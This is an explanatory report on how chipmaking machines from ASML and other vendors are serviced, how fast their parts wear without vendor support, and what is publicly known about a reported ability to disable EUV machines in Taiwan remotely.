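# Vendor servicing and remote disabling of chipmaking equipment

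## Chipmaking machines, their makers and the meaning of servicing

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment turns blank discs of silicon (wafers) into computer chips. A handful of companies in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan build most of the advanced machines and sell them to chip factories (fabs), many of them in East Asia. After the sale, the company that built a machine (its vendor) normally services it. Servicing includes installing, calibrating and repairing the machine, replacing its parts, updating its software and advising the fab on its use. Some of this work happens remotely, and field service engineers do some of it inside the fab.

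A fab that lost this support would lose output sooner or later. Dutch and US rules already limit the servicing of some machines in China, and since 2024 people have publicly discussed whether a vendor could switch a machine off from abroad. Whether withholding service or disabling machines would give a government usable leverage over another country's chip production depends on how a fab works and which companies make which machines.

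### From wafer to chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. The fab builds the stack from the bottom up, repeating the same cycle for each layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch lithography company's annual report for 2025, divides the cycle into seven steps.

First a deposition machine lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine, or scanner, then projects light through or off a mask that carries the layer's pattern. It shrinks the image and focuses it on a small patch of the wafer, then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next patch. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist, and an etching machine uses reactive gases to eat away the material that the resist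 leaves exposed. On some layers the fab also fires ions into the silicon to adjust its electrical properties. Then it strips off the remaining resist, and the wafer goes back for its next film.

Each pass adds only one pattern, so an advanced chip needs dozens of passes. According to ASML, making a chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. The order of the steps is fixed. A fab with a full set of scanners but no working etching machines can't make chips, and neither can a fab with etching machines but no working scanners. Fabs own several of most machines, so one breakdown only slows production, but losing every machine of one type stops it.

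A scanner can also keep running but drift out of calibration, which may leave it little more useful than one that has stopped. The pattern on one layer has to line up with the pattern beneath it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and even a slight error can ruin the chip. Fabs therefore measure wafers throughout the process and feed corrections back to the scanner.

### EUV and immersion DUV

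The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus the light, and k₁ reflects the contribution of mask design and processing. For dense patterns, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a reasonable working value.

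Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, so the formula gives a feature size of roughly 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They can print features of about 12 nanometres at the usual numerical aperture of 0.33, and the newest model, with an aperture of 0.55, can print features of about 7 nanometres.

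Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is hard to make. According to ASML, a generator inside the machine shoots out droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. ASML is the only company that builds EUV lithography machines.

Immersion machines can make chips finer than the 43-nanometre figure suggests, because a fab can split a dense pattern over several exposures. This method, known as multiple patterning, requires extra masks and steps and creates more chances of misalignment. Up to a point, therefore, EUV and immersion DUV differ largely in cost and yield (the share of chips that work). TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, made its first "7-nanometre" chips with immersion machines alone, but uses EUV for the 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre generations.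 (These names are labels for generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) In China, where no fab has been able to buy an EUV machine, engineers have pushed immersion further, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from this costlier, lower-yielding process, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+.

Chipmakers still use the older DUV machines alongside EUV. ASML calls DUV systems the workhorses of the industry because they print most of the layers on a chip, while EUV prints the most intricate ones. A fab in Taiwan that lost its EUV machines would be unable to make its most advanced chips, but losing its DUV machines would stop nearly all of its production.

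AI processors need a great many transistors, packed densely enough to run fast without using too much power. Achieving that density requires either EUV or laborious multiple patterning. The processors also need large amounts of fast DRAM, a computer's working memory, and the leading DRAM makers now print some layers with EUV too.

### The vendors and the fabs

No single country supplies a whole production line. The vendors that matter most here are these:

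| Vendor | Country | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography: all EUV and most immersion DUV |
| Nikon | Japan | DUV lithography, including immersion |
| ASM International | Netherlands | Deposition, especially films built up one atomic layer at a time |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, ion implantation |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching and deposition |
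| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating and developing, deposition, etching |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

ASML and ASM International are easy to mix up, but they have long been separate companies. ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between ASM International and Philips.

A fab can often choose between vendors when buying deposition and etching machines. Once a machine is installed, the fab has much less choice about who services it, because a rival's engineers do not have the parts, software or drawings. For lithography, the choice is narrow even when buying, because only ASML sells EUV machines and only ASML and Nikon sell immersion machines.

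China has its own vendors, which are stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. His forecast deserves some skepticism because he is an industry advocate and the newspaper that published it is state-run.

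Among the customers, TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. These processors count as "advanced-node chips" under US export rules, which define the term by technical thresholds. The term also covers advanced memory chips, which other companies make. SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker and the main manufacturer of Huawei's processors. Hua Hong, also a contract chipmaker, mostly makes older generations of chips. CXMT makes DRAM, and YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data without power. YMTC builds its memory cells in tall stacks, so it relies more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Some newer firms linked to Huawei, including SwaySure and Pengxinwei in Shenzhen, also have their own fabs.

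### ASML's installed base and what it earns from it

A vendor's installed base is all of its machines at work in customers' fabs. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. It sold 418 lithography systems in 2024 and 327 in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report, so its installed base must run to thousands. The 2025 sales comprised 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines. The company expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines and about 130 immersion machines in 2026, its chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in a results interview published by ASML (2026).

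Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, a model from the early 1990s, still run, but keeping them going until at least 2035 has required work from ASML. It has had to redesign electronic components that suppliers no longer support and recover knowledge that was being lost as its engineers retired. Such work would presumably be even harder for a fab maintaining a far more complex machine without the manufacturer's help.

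ASML reports its income from existing machines as a single line, "net service and field option sales". In 2025 this came to €8.2 billion, a quarter of total sales of €32.7 billion and 26% more than the year before. Growth has sped up since. Sales were €2.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and €2.76 billion in the second, according to a press release from ASML (2026), and €3.29 billion in the third, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). The company expects about €3.7 billion in the fourth, according to *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That would make about €12.2 billion for the year, roughly 50% more than in 2025 and already within the €11–13 billion that ASML projected for 2030 in November 2024.

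These sums overstate what fabs pay to keep running because they combine maintenance with upgrades that make old machines faster, as the German technology site Heise notes in *Lithography systems*. Upgrades have driven much of the recent growth. AI demand exceeds capacity, so customers will take any extra productivity they can get.

Sources differ on whether China's 33% share of ASML's sales in 2025 refers to total sales or only system sales. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, calls it a share of total sales, while *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, by the investment research firm Zacks, calls it a share of system sales, down from 41% in 2024. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of total sales in 2026, and Zhang reports that the company still expected this in October.

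The difference affects how much Chinese spending appears to have changed. A fifth of the €44–45 billion that ASML now expects for 2026 is about €9 billion. If Caixin Global has the right base, Chinese customers paid €10.8 billion in 2025 and their spending is falling by about a sixth. If Zacks has the right base, they paid about €8.1 billion for machines, plus servicing, and their total spending has hardly changed. Either way, the drop from 33% to 20% is largely due to growth elsewhere, and China remains a very large customer.

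Servicing is a small part of that. According to IO+, the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is $1–1.5 billion, or some 10–15% of what the company earned worldwide from service and upgrades in 2025. IO+ also puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs at more than 300. That figure probably covers only the more advanced ones, since ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone and China was a leading buyer.

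### Refusing a sale, withdrawing service and disabling a machine

Refusing to sell a chipmaking machine, ceasing to service it and disabling it remotely work at different speeds and need different people to cooperate, though public debate tends to treat them as one act.

Refusing a sale keeps a new machine out of a fab. The vendor can decide this alone, or a government can block the sale by withholding an export licence, which ASML needs from the Dutch authorities for both EUV and immersion DUV machines. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked what would have been the first sale of an EUV machine to China. The buyer has no say in a refusal, but the refusal takes time to affect chip supply. Heise estimates that more than a year passes between the delivery of a scanner and the arrival in shops of chips from a new production line. Machines already delivered keep working,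 and buyers who expect a ban can stock up before it takes effect. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

Unlike a refusal to sell, service withdrawal affects machines a fab already has. The vendor stops sending parts, software and engineers. The machines keep running at first, but as parts wear out and calibration drifts, they stop working over weeks, months or years, depending on the type of machine and the fab's stock of spare parts.

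A vendor may withdraw support by choice, as some companies do when they leave a market, or because a government forbids the work. But one government can rarely remove all the support that a fab receives. The US government has direct authority over Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. To stop ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron from servicing machines, it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree, or a legal claim over foreign machines that contain US technology. A bill now before Congress would assert that claim. Withdrawal again does not require the fab's consent, but the fab can resist more effectively here by hoarding parts, training its own engineers or stripping one machine to keep others running. Withdrawal is also fairly easy to reverse, at least early on, which makes it a more useful threat than destroying the machine.

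Remote disabling means deliberately stopping a machine from working, from outside the fab. If it succeeds, it takes effect immediately. It requires a mechanism inside the machine, such as a command that locks it, and a connection to the machine that the fab has not cut. The vendor would have to disable the machine itself or give someone else the means to do so. Export licensing alone does not give a government this power, because refusing a licence stops a company from supplying something but does not oblige it to disable what it has already supplied.

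The fab's attitude matters most in this case, since the fab controls its own building and network. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, but in that scenario the machines' owner cooperates with the vendor. A Chinese fab that feared remote disabling could disconnect its machines. Vendor software evidently goes into working machines routinely, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told ASML's interviewer in July 2026 that a lot of the upgrade business is now "software led". This is weak evidence of remote access, however, because a fab can let an engineer install an update without giving anyone abroad a standing connection.

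Withdrawing service could come close to disabling a machine that needed the vendor's password to restart after a fault, or that ran on a software licence that expired. The vendor would only have to withhold the password or let the licence lapse, and the machine would stop at the next fault or expiry date, far sooner than its parts would wear out.

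## How lithography and deposition machines are kept running

A chipmaking machine that loses its vendor's support runs until a part wears out, its calibration drifts too far, or a fault appears that nobody in the fab can diagnose. A password or an expiring licence can stop it sooner. Parts wear out at very different rates. Some parts of an EUV machine have lasted only a few weeks, while its main mirrors are meant to last as long as the machine.

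ASML's engineers spent years persuading customers that the EUV light source could run reliably, and in doing so published a lot about what failed and how long repairs took. Much less is public about immersion DUV machines, the most advanced lithography machines in Chinese fabs, or about deposition and etching machines.

### Availability and the wait for a part

Fabs judge a machine by its availability, the share of its scheduled running time in which it was actually able to run:

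availability = uptime / scheduled time

Companies differ in what they count when they report availability. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, put the availability of ASML's EUV light source in customers' fabs above 85% over 13 weeks, but that figure left out upgrades, some repairs, and any breakdowns elsewhere in the machine.

For a part that needs regular replacement, the formula becomes:

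availability = T / (T + R + W)

A machine's availability, the share of time it can run, is T / (T + R + W), where T is the average running time between replacements of a part, R is the repair time, and W is the time the machine stands idle waiting for the part. Suppose a part lasts 1,000 hours and takes 8 hours to replace. With a spare on the shelf, availability is 1,000 / 1,008, or 99.2%. It falls to 96.9% if the part takes a day to arrive, 74% if it takes two weeks, and 32% if it takes 90 days.

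A real machine has many such parts, and their delays add up. With five parts like this one, failing at different times, availability is 96% if the spares are on the shelf, 86% if each takes a day to arrive, and 37% if each takes two weeks. With two-week waits, the machine is idle most of the time even though the fab can still get every part.

Vendors keep spares close to their customers. ASML reports that it meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, and that a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, a two-week wait would cost about €20 million. A fab can avoid the wait by stocking its own spares, but only for parts that it expects to need and that the vendor will sell in advance.

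EUV machines have been less dependable than DUV machines, though the gap has narrowed. In July 2019, availability was about 70% for the worst-performing fifth of EUV machines and close to 85% for the best fifth, compared with 95% for DUV, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), a report on an ASML talk. By mid-2021, EUV availability ranged from 75% to 95%, according to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of another ASML talk.

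### The EUV light source

The equipment that turns tin droplets into EUV light needs more frequent attention than the rest of the machine. According to Böwering and Meier (2020), in *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light*, this equipment's availability is particularly affected by the uptime of the laser and the lifetimes of the droplet generator and the mirror that collects the light.

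The **droplet generator** is a heated vessel of liquid tin. Gas pressure forces the tin through a filter and out of a fine nozzle, and a vibrating element breaks the jet into small droplets that merge in flight into larger ones. The droplets in Fomenkov's slides are 27 micrometres across, about a third the width of a human hair. At 50,000 droplets a second, the machine uses roughly 300 grams of tin a day. A nozzle this fine can clog, which is presumably why the tin is filtered first, and the machine produces no light without droplets.

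In 2014 a droplet generator ran for about 100 hours. By July 2019 ASML was reporting more than 1,000 hours, according to WikiChip Fuse, though that November Fomenkov gave the average in customers' fabs as more than 700. The higher figure may describe the better units. On these figures, a generator lasted between four and six weeks, and generators probably last longer now. Refilling one with tin also meant shutting down the source until ASML introduced the NXE:3400C, which can be refilled while running. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (2021) credits this automated tin supply and a redesigned vessel with raising availability in the field.

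ASML develops the EUV light source in San Diego, at the former Cymer, a laser company it bought. A fab can't order a droplet generator from a competitor, because no other company sells a working EUV machine.

The drive laser, which vaporises the tin droplets, is a carbon dioxide laser with an output of more than 20 kilowatts. It stands on the floor below the scanner with its cooling equipment and the radio-frequency generators that power it. A small laser produces a pulse, a chain of amplifiers strengthens it, and mirrors carry it up to the droplet (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017, *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*). A failure in any of these parts can cut off the EUV light or leave too little to print with.

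The German company Trumpf makes the laser. Martin Sauter, who runs its service business, puts the laser's availability above 99% in an undated interview (Schilling, *The reliability of our products is key*), which still allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year. Sauter says most of the service work is preventive and Trumpf has trained ASML's staff to do more than 95% of it. For the rest, Trumpf offers telephone help within 30 minutes and can send its own specialists. A fab with a serious laser fault may therefore depend on companies in two countries, ASML and Trumpf, and it reaches Trumpf through ASML.

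Trumpf and ASML don't publish how often amplifiers or generators need replacing. According to *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017), the two optics most prone to tin contamination are the collector and the last mirror that steers the laser beam, which is vulnerable because it sits so close to the plasma.

The collector is a curved mirror about 65 centimetres across that gathers light from the plasma and directs it into the scanner. It faces upwards near the bottom of the chamber, so tin lands on it. Some of the tin arrives as vapour and fine particles, and some falls from the chamber walls as molten drops several millimetres wide. As Böwering and Meier explain, a layer of tin only a few nanometres thick makes the part of the mirror it covers almost useless.

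ASML has made the mirror last far longer. The table shows how much reflectivity the mirror lost per billion laser pulses, and how long it would take to lose a tenth of its reflectivity if the source fired continuously at 50,000 pulses a second.

| Machine or date | Loss per billion pulses | Firing time to lose 10% | Time to swap the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 0.6% | 4 days | 120 hours |
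| NXE:3350B | 0.4% | 6 days | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 0.15% | 15 days | 28 hours |
| ASML's 2021 figure | 0.05% | 46 days | under 8 hours (NXE:3400C design) |

The first three rows and the last swap time come from Fomenkov, and the 2021 loss comes from Chen. The 10% is only a reference point, since fabs can let a mirror degrade further before they replace it.

ASML's EUV light sources now typically run for well over a year between mirror swaps, according to *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, an undated article in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. If a scanner fires 60% of the time, the share that Fomenkov and colleagues used in 2017, it fires about 950 billion pulses a year. That is nearly five times the 200 billion pulses over which a mirror lost a tenth of its reflectivity in 2021. The mirrors' protection must have improved again, or fabs now accept less reflective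 mirrors, or both.

The gain may not last. Heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML plans to double the number of droplets to 100,000 a second. If a mirror still survived the same number of pulses, it would last half as long.

A fab that couldn't get a new collector mirror would lose output gradually at first. If a scanner spends 60% of its time exposing wafers and the mirror loses 30% of its reflectivity, each exposure takes 1/0.7 times as long and output falls by about a fifth. The fab would probably have to stop using the scanner well before the mirror lost all its reflectivity, because tin builds up in patches and the scanner needs even light to print properly.

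When the collector mirror's reflectivity falls too low, it is usually taken out and cleaned elsewhere with frozen carbon dioxide or chemicals, and sometimes its surface is refurbished. Böwering and Meier tested gentler methods on silicon wafers up to 15 centimetres across. They seeded tin splashes with grey tin, a brittle form of the metal, and cooled them to between −30 and −45 °C. Within 12 to 17 hours the splashes had also turned into grey tin and come loose. A jet of carbon dioxide snow removed them within seconds, though a less pure grade of the gas left a residue.

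Böwering and Meier used laboratory samples far smaller than a collector, and they weren't trying to help a fab cope without ASML. Still, their results suggest that removing the tin is not the hardest part. Scraping off a firmly stuck drop can take some of the reflective coating with it, and the coating is made of many thin layers that only a specialist can restore.

### Gas, mirrors, stages and sensors

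**Hydrogen and vacuum.** Air absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to pump it out. The chamber instead holds hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The hydrogen slows the fast tin ions flying towards the collector, carries away heat and reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas that the pumps remove. It suits this work because it absorbs little EUV light and becomes chemically active in the beam, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021).

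The machine has to stop if its vacuum pumps fail, and tin starts to build up on the collector if the hydrogen flow that protects it fails. A fab can buy hydrogen from many suppliers, and vacuum pumps come from specialist firms that also sell to other industries. Pumps need regular overhauls, but a fab is more likely to be able to arrange these without ASML than to find a droplet generator. The pumps also affect how long other repairs take, because the vessel must be pumped down again after it is opened to change a collector.

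**Mirrors in the scanner.** Beyond the collector, more mirrors shape the light, reflect it off the mask and focus it on the wafer. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT develops these optics with ASML. Each mirror reflects less than 70% of the light. In an example from Fomenkov and colleagues, ten reflections at 67% leave about 2% of the light at the wafer. Because the losses compound, the wafer would receive 14% less light if all ten mirrors fell from 67% to 66%.

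These mirrors aren't routinely replaced. They have to keep their reflectivity for the scanner's whole life, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma*, and they sit further from the tin than the collector does. Losing access to Zeiss would therefore not immediately affect a working machine, but if one of its mirrors were damaged, the fab would have no other supplier to turn to.

**Wafer stages.** The stage carries the wafer under the light and makes a separate pass for each patch the scanner prints. In ASML's tests a wafer has 96 patches, so at 125 wafers an hour the stage makes 12,000 passes an hour and must hold its position to within nanometres on each one. Cables, hoses and moving parts wear, and dirt on the surface that holds the wafer can push a small area out of focus. Published replacement intervals are hard to find.

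Calibration probably matters more than wear. A fab may print one layer on one machine and the next layer on another, so its machines have to match closely. ASML specified the NXE:3400B to match other machines to within 2 nanometres. An engineer who replaces part of a stage has to measure the stage again and correct its errors before the machine is usable, even if it moves perfectly well.

**Sensors.** The laser in the light source has to hit 27-micrometre droplets moving at about 80 metres a second. Cameras and detectors track the droplets and measure the light, and a controller adjusts the laser's aim and timing. If these sensors fail, the laser misses. Other sensors in the scanner find the marks on the wafer and check its height.

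ASML has been reducing the skilled labour that maintenance requires. The vessel it introduced in 2019 has separate doors for changing the collector and for other service, has measuring instruments mounted directly on it, and no longer needs an engineer to adjust the laser beam by hand. Fomenkov expected repairs, from diagnosis to restart, to take between a quarter and a third as long as before. A fab may therefore find a newer machine easier to maintain without ASML, provided the fab has the parts.

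### Immersion DUV machines

An immersion machine gets its light from an excimer laser, so it has no tin, collector or hydrogen plasma. In the laser, an electrical discharge between two electrodes makes argon and fluorine form short-lived molecules that emit light at 193 nanometres. Every pulse erodes the electrodes a little, and the fluorine corrodes the inside of the chamber. The laser can draw in fresh gas, but eventually an engineer has to replace the chamber. The intense ultraviolet light also damages the glass and coatings of the optics that narrow it to a single colour.

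Two companies make most of these lasers: Cymer, which belongs to ASML, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Replacing an exhausted laser normally requires at least one ASML engineer, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Because Gigaphoton is outside ASML, the laser is a less complete chokepoint than the EUV source. But Gigaphoton could help only if the Japanese government allowed it, and the new laser would have to work with ASML's scanner.

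Without new laser modules, an immersion machine loses power and stability, and then stops. The modules are likely to be the first wear part to halt it, though how soon depends on how hard the fab runs the machine.

The other maintenance mostly corrects drift. The lens absorbs a little of the light passing through it, warms up and changes shape very slightly, which distorts the image. The scanner predicts this heating from the mask and the dose, and adjusts parts of the lens to compensate. The predictions depend on calibration, so an ageing lens or a new laser may require new measurements. The lens should last for many years.

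The immersion hood is a ring beneath the lens that supplies ultrapure water and removes it as the wafer moves quickly underneath. Bubbles, stray droplets and flecks of resist that have come loose in the water can leave defects on the wafer. Engineers clean the hood and replace it when its surfaces wear. A fab could put off some of this work and accept more defects, so neglect may lower yield even while the machine's uptime stays high.

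Stage calibration matters even more here than on an EUV machine, because Chinese fabs use multiple patterning in place of EUV, and each exposure must be placed precisely between the others. A scanner that had drifted by a few nanometres might still be fine for older chips but useless for AI processors. The fab could then move the machine to less demanding layers, which would reduce the loss, but it would still need an accurate scanner for the most demanding ones.

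With all this upkeep, DUV machines reached 95% availability in 2019. Because they had ASML's full support, that figure is weak evidence of how reliable they would be without it.

### Deposition and etching machines

Deposition and etching machines wear out their parts in normal use. A deposition machine coats the inside of its own chamber along with the wafer. If the coating grows too thick, it flakes and drops particles onto the wafers below. The machine removes much of it by running a cleaning gas between batches, but technicians still have to open the chamber from time to time and swap dirty parts for clean ones. In etching machines, the gases that eat away the film also eat away the chamber. After either kind of cleaning, the fab runs test wafers until the chamber gives steady results again.

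| Part | What it does | How it fails | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showerhead | Spreads gas evenly over the wafer | Holes clog or widen | Uneven film or etch |
| Wafer chuck | Holds the wafer and controls its temperature | Surface wears, electrical insulation breaks down | Wafer slips or heats unevenly |
| Radio-frequency generator | Powers the plasma | Electronics fail | Chamber stops |
| Vacuum pump | Removes spent gas | Powder and corrosive gas damage it | Chamber stops |
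| Valve | Starts and stops the gas | Seals wear after many cycles | Leaks or wrong doses |

Valves wear especially quickly in machines that build films one atomic layer at a time, because each layer needs several pulses of gas and a film may need hundreds of layers.

Trumpf also makes radio-frequency generators for coating machines, and services them quite differently from its EUV lasers. The customer replaces a faulty generator and sends it to a repair centre, so no engineer has to visit, according to Christian Casar, who runs that side of the company's service business. Casar gives the failure rate as 1% but not the period it covers. If it is a yearly rate, a fab would average one failure a year for every hundred generators and could operate for a long time with a modest stock of spares.

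These machines seem to need hands-on work more often than scanners do, yet they leave the fab less dependent on a single vendor. Much of the work is cleaning and swapping parts, which the fab's own technicians can learn. Many of the parts come from specialist suppliers, and a ceramic ring or a showerhead is far easier to copy than a scanner's optics. If a machine fails permanently, the fab may be able to buy a replacement from another company. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though their makers would struggle to replace a whole fleet quickly. It sees no such substitute for ASML's scanners.

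Substitute parts and machines are rarely interchangeable with the originals, because fabs develop the settings for each step on a particular machine, often over months. A copied showerhead with slightly different holes can change the film enough to ruin yield, and a machine from another vendor needs its own settings and a long round of tests. Advanced-node chips tolerate such differences least, so fabs depend most on the original vendor when making the chips that export controls target.

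### Who does the work

About 10,000 ASML employees, close to a quarter of its workforce, work in customer support. They include service engineers and specialists who help fabs tune their processes. A separate ASML recruitment page, *Become a customer support engineer*, refers to more than 6,000 engineers looking after more than 4,000 machines. Neither page is dated. The smaller number may be older or may leave out staff who aren't engineers.

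Based on the smaller numbers, ASML has about one and a half support engineers per machine. Covering one post around the clock takes at least four people, so roughly one engineer can be on duty for every three machines. This is an average, and the ratio is probably higher for EUV machines and much lower for old scanners. Even so, it shows that servicing involves far more work than an annual inspection. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and change parts.

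ASML's first-line field service engineers do the planned maintenance and familiar repairs, and call on second-line specialists when they get stuck. ASML's *Technical Support Engineer*, an advertisement for one such specialist in Phoenix, describes the job as giving technical expertise to the local team and the customer when a problem escalates. Engineers normally specialise in EUV, DUV or measuring machines, but ASML has been training some staff at Intel's site in Chandler, Arizona, on both EUV and DUV scanners, according to ASML's *Technical Support Generalist*.

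A fab that hired away ASML's local first-line engineers would gain people who know the routine work well. It would still lack the specialists those engineers used to call and the records of how the same faults appeared on other customers' machines.

Chipmakers do some of the maintenance themselves. ASML trains customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and gives customers manuals, courses and some software tools through an online portal. Under a joint service contract, the fab's technicians handle an agreed set of tasks and the vendor's engineers do the rest. These contracts are confidential, so the share of the work a typical fab could do alone is not publicly known.

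Large customers can do a lot to keep their machines running. According to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, TSMC reduced unplanned stops by using models to predict when EUV machines would need attention, servicing them early, and improving their cooling and vibration control. But TSMC had a large fleet to learn from and access to ASML's parts and engineers. A fab with only a few machines and no vendor support would find this much harder.

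The sensors in a modern scanner take readings constantly, and engineers use these readings to spot a failing part before it stops the machine. ASML says it uses predictive methods to schedule maintenance around customers' production, and its *Annual Report 2025* mentions support engineers using AI to diagnose machines in the field.

Some of this work is done remotely. ASML's *Senior Technical Support Engineer*, a job advertisement for its global support centre for DUV in Arizona, combines advanced diagnostics with helping field teams across regions. The job allows hybrid working and involves 25% travel, so the holder would solve many problems without being in the fab. This doesn't show that anyone in Arizona has a live connection to a customer's scanner, because an engineer on site can copy the error logs, take them out of the fab and send them on. Fabs that guard their process secrets have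 good reason to prefer this method. Even where a connection exists, it may allow support staff to read a machine's data but not control the machine, a distinction that becomes important in the reported plans for Taiwan.

Losing remote help would mainly increase R, the time a repair takes. Suppose the engineers in the earlier example need 80 hours to find and fix each fault instead of 8. With five such parts and every spare in stock, availability falls from 96% to 71%.

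**Software and calibration data.** ASML describes its scanners as a hybrid of hardware and software, and says in its annual report for 2025 that they could not print the smallest features without the control software it develops. Software already installed in a fab should keep correcting the scanner after the vendor leaves. The fab would have trouble when something changed, for example if a replacement part needed its own calibration file or a repair required a diagnostic program that only ASML's engineers could open.

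How much of this the vendor keeps to itself is poorly documented. ASML gives customers some tools and documents. It also has a large database of best practices and performance comparisons drawn from many customers' machines, which no single customer could reproduce.

Vendors ship new parts and also take back worn ones, repair them and send them out again. In 2025 ASML reused 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factory. A fab that lost its vendor would also lose this repair service, and somebody else would have to learn to repair its broken modules. That would involve much more than copying what ASML makes, because ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

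### Which loss would stop a machine first

The ranking below runs roughly from the soonest stoppage to the latest. It assumes that the vendor stops all support and that the fab has no spare parts and hasn't found another supplier. Where vendors haven't published intervals, the times are estimates based on how the part wears.

| What the fab loses | When a machine could stop | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
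| Expert help with difficult faults | At the next such fault, which could be tomorrow or many months away | Job descriptions confirm the need, but not how often it arises |
| EUV droplet generators | 4–6 weeks after the last change on 2019 figures, probably longer now | Good, but old |
| Chamber parts for deposition and etching | Weeks to months | Thin |
| Calibration of stages, lenses and immersion hoods | Weeks to months, with yield falling first | Thin |
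| Excimer laser modules for DUV | Probably months | Thin |
| EUV collector mirrors | Around a year or more, with output falling first | Fairly good |
| Drive laser parts | Unpredictable | Availability figure only |
| Main lenses and mirrors | Many years, barring damage | Design aims only |
| Software updates | No stop until a repair or new part needs them | Very thin |

These times run from the last replacement, so when a vendor left, the average machine would be about halfway through the life of each part. A droplet generator that lasts 1,000 hours would have about 500 hours left, or three weeks.

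Spares and alternative suppliers change the ranking. Chamber parts wear out early, but a fab can stockpile them and often buy them elsewhere. Collectors last much longer, but each is a large precision mirror that few companies in the world could make. Expert help stays near the top however many spares the fab holds, because new faults can't be diagnosed in advance.

For China, the most serious gap in the evidence concerns immersion DUV. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, so the extensive documentation on EUV droplet generators and collectors is of little help in assessing them. That requires knowing how long an excimer laser lasts under heavy use and how far a scanner drifts in six months without ASML's engineers, but the companies that have this information don't publish it.

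## The reported ability to disable EUV machines in Taiwan

The claim that a vendor could switch off chipmaking machines from abroad rests mainly on one Bloomberg report from May 2024. The report concerned EUV machines in Taiwan, not the DUV machines that Chinese fabs depend on. Bloomberg did not name its sources or explain how a shutdown would work. Other outlets then repeated the story and added details that Bloomberg had not reported.

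### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg published the story on 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated Lai Ching-te as president. The story, which Bloomberg Law carried as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), reported that ASML and TSMC "have ways to disable" the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invades.

The Taipei Times (2024) printed nearly all of Bloomberg's report, including which sources had made which claims. Two people said that US officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML to discuss the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had simulated a possible invasion to assess the risks. Bloomberg did not report the results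 of the simulations.

The shut-off applied only to EUV machines. Bloomberg described the mechanism very briefly, saying that the machines need regular servicing and updates and that "as part of that" ASML can remotely force a shut-off that would act as a kill switch. Its sources also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Bloomberg reported this separately from the remote shut-off, so its sources apparently meant that the shut-off involved more than withholding parts.

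ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply. ASML also declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register, a British technology site, but confirmed that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance (*ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests*, 2024).

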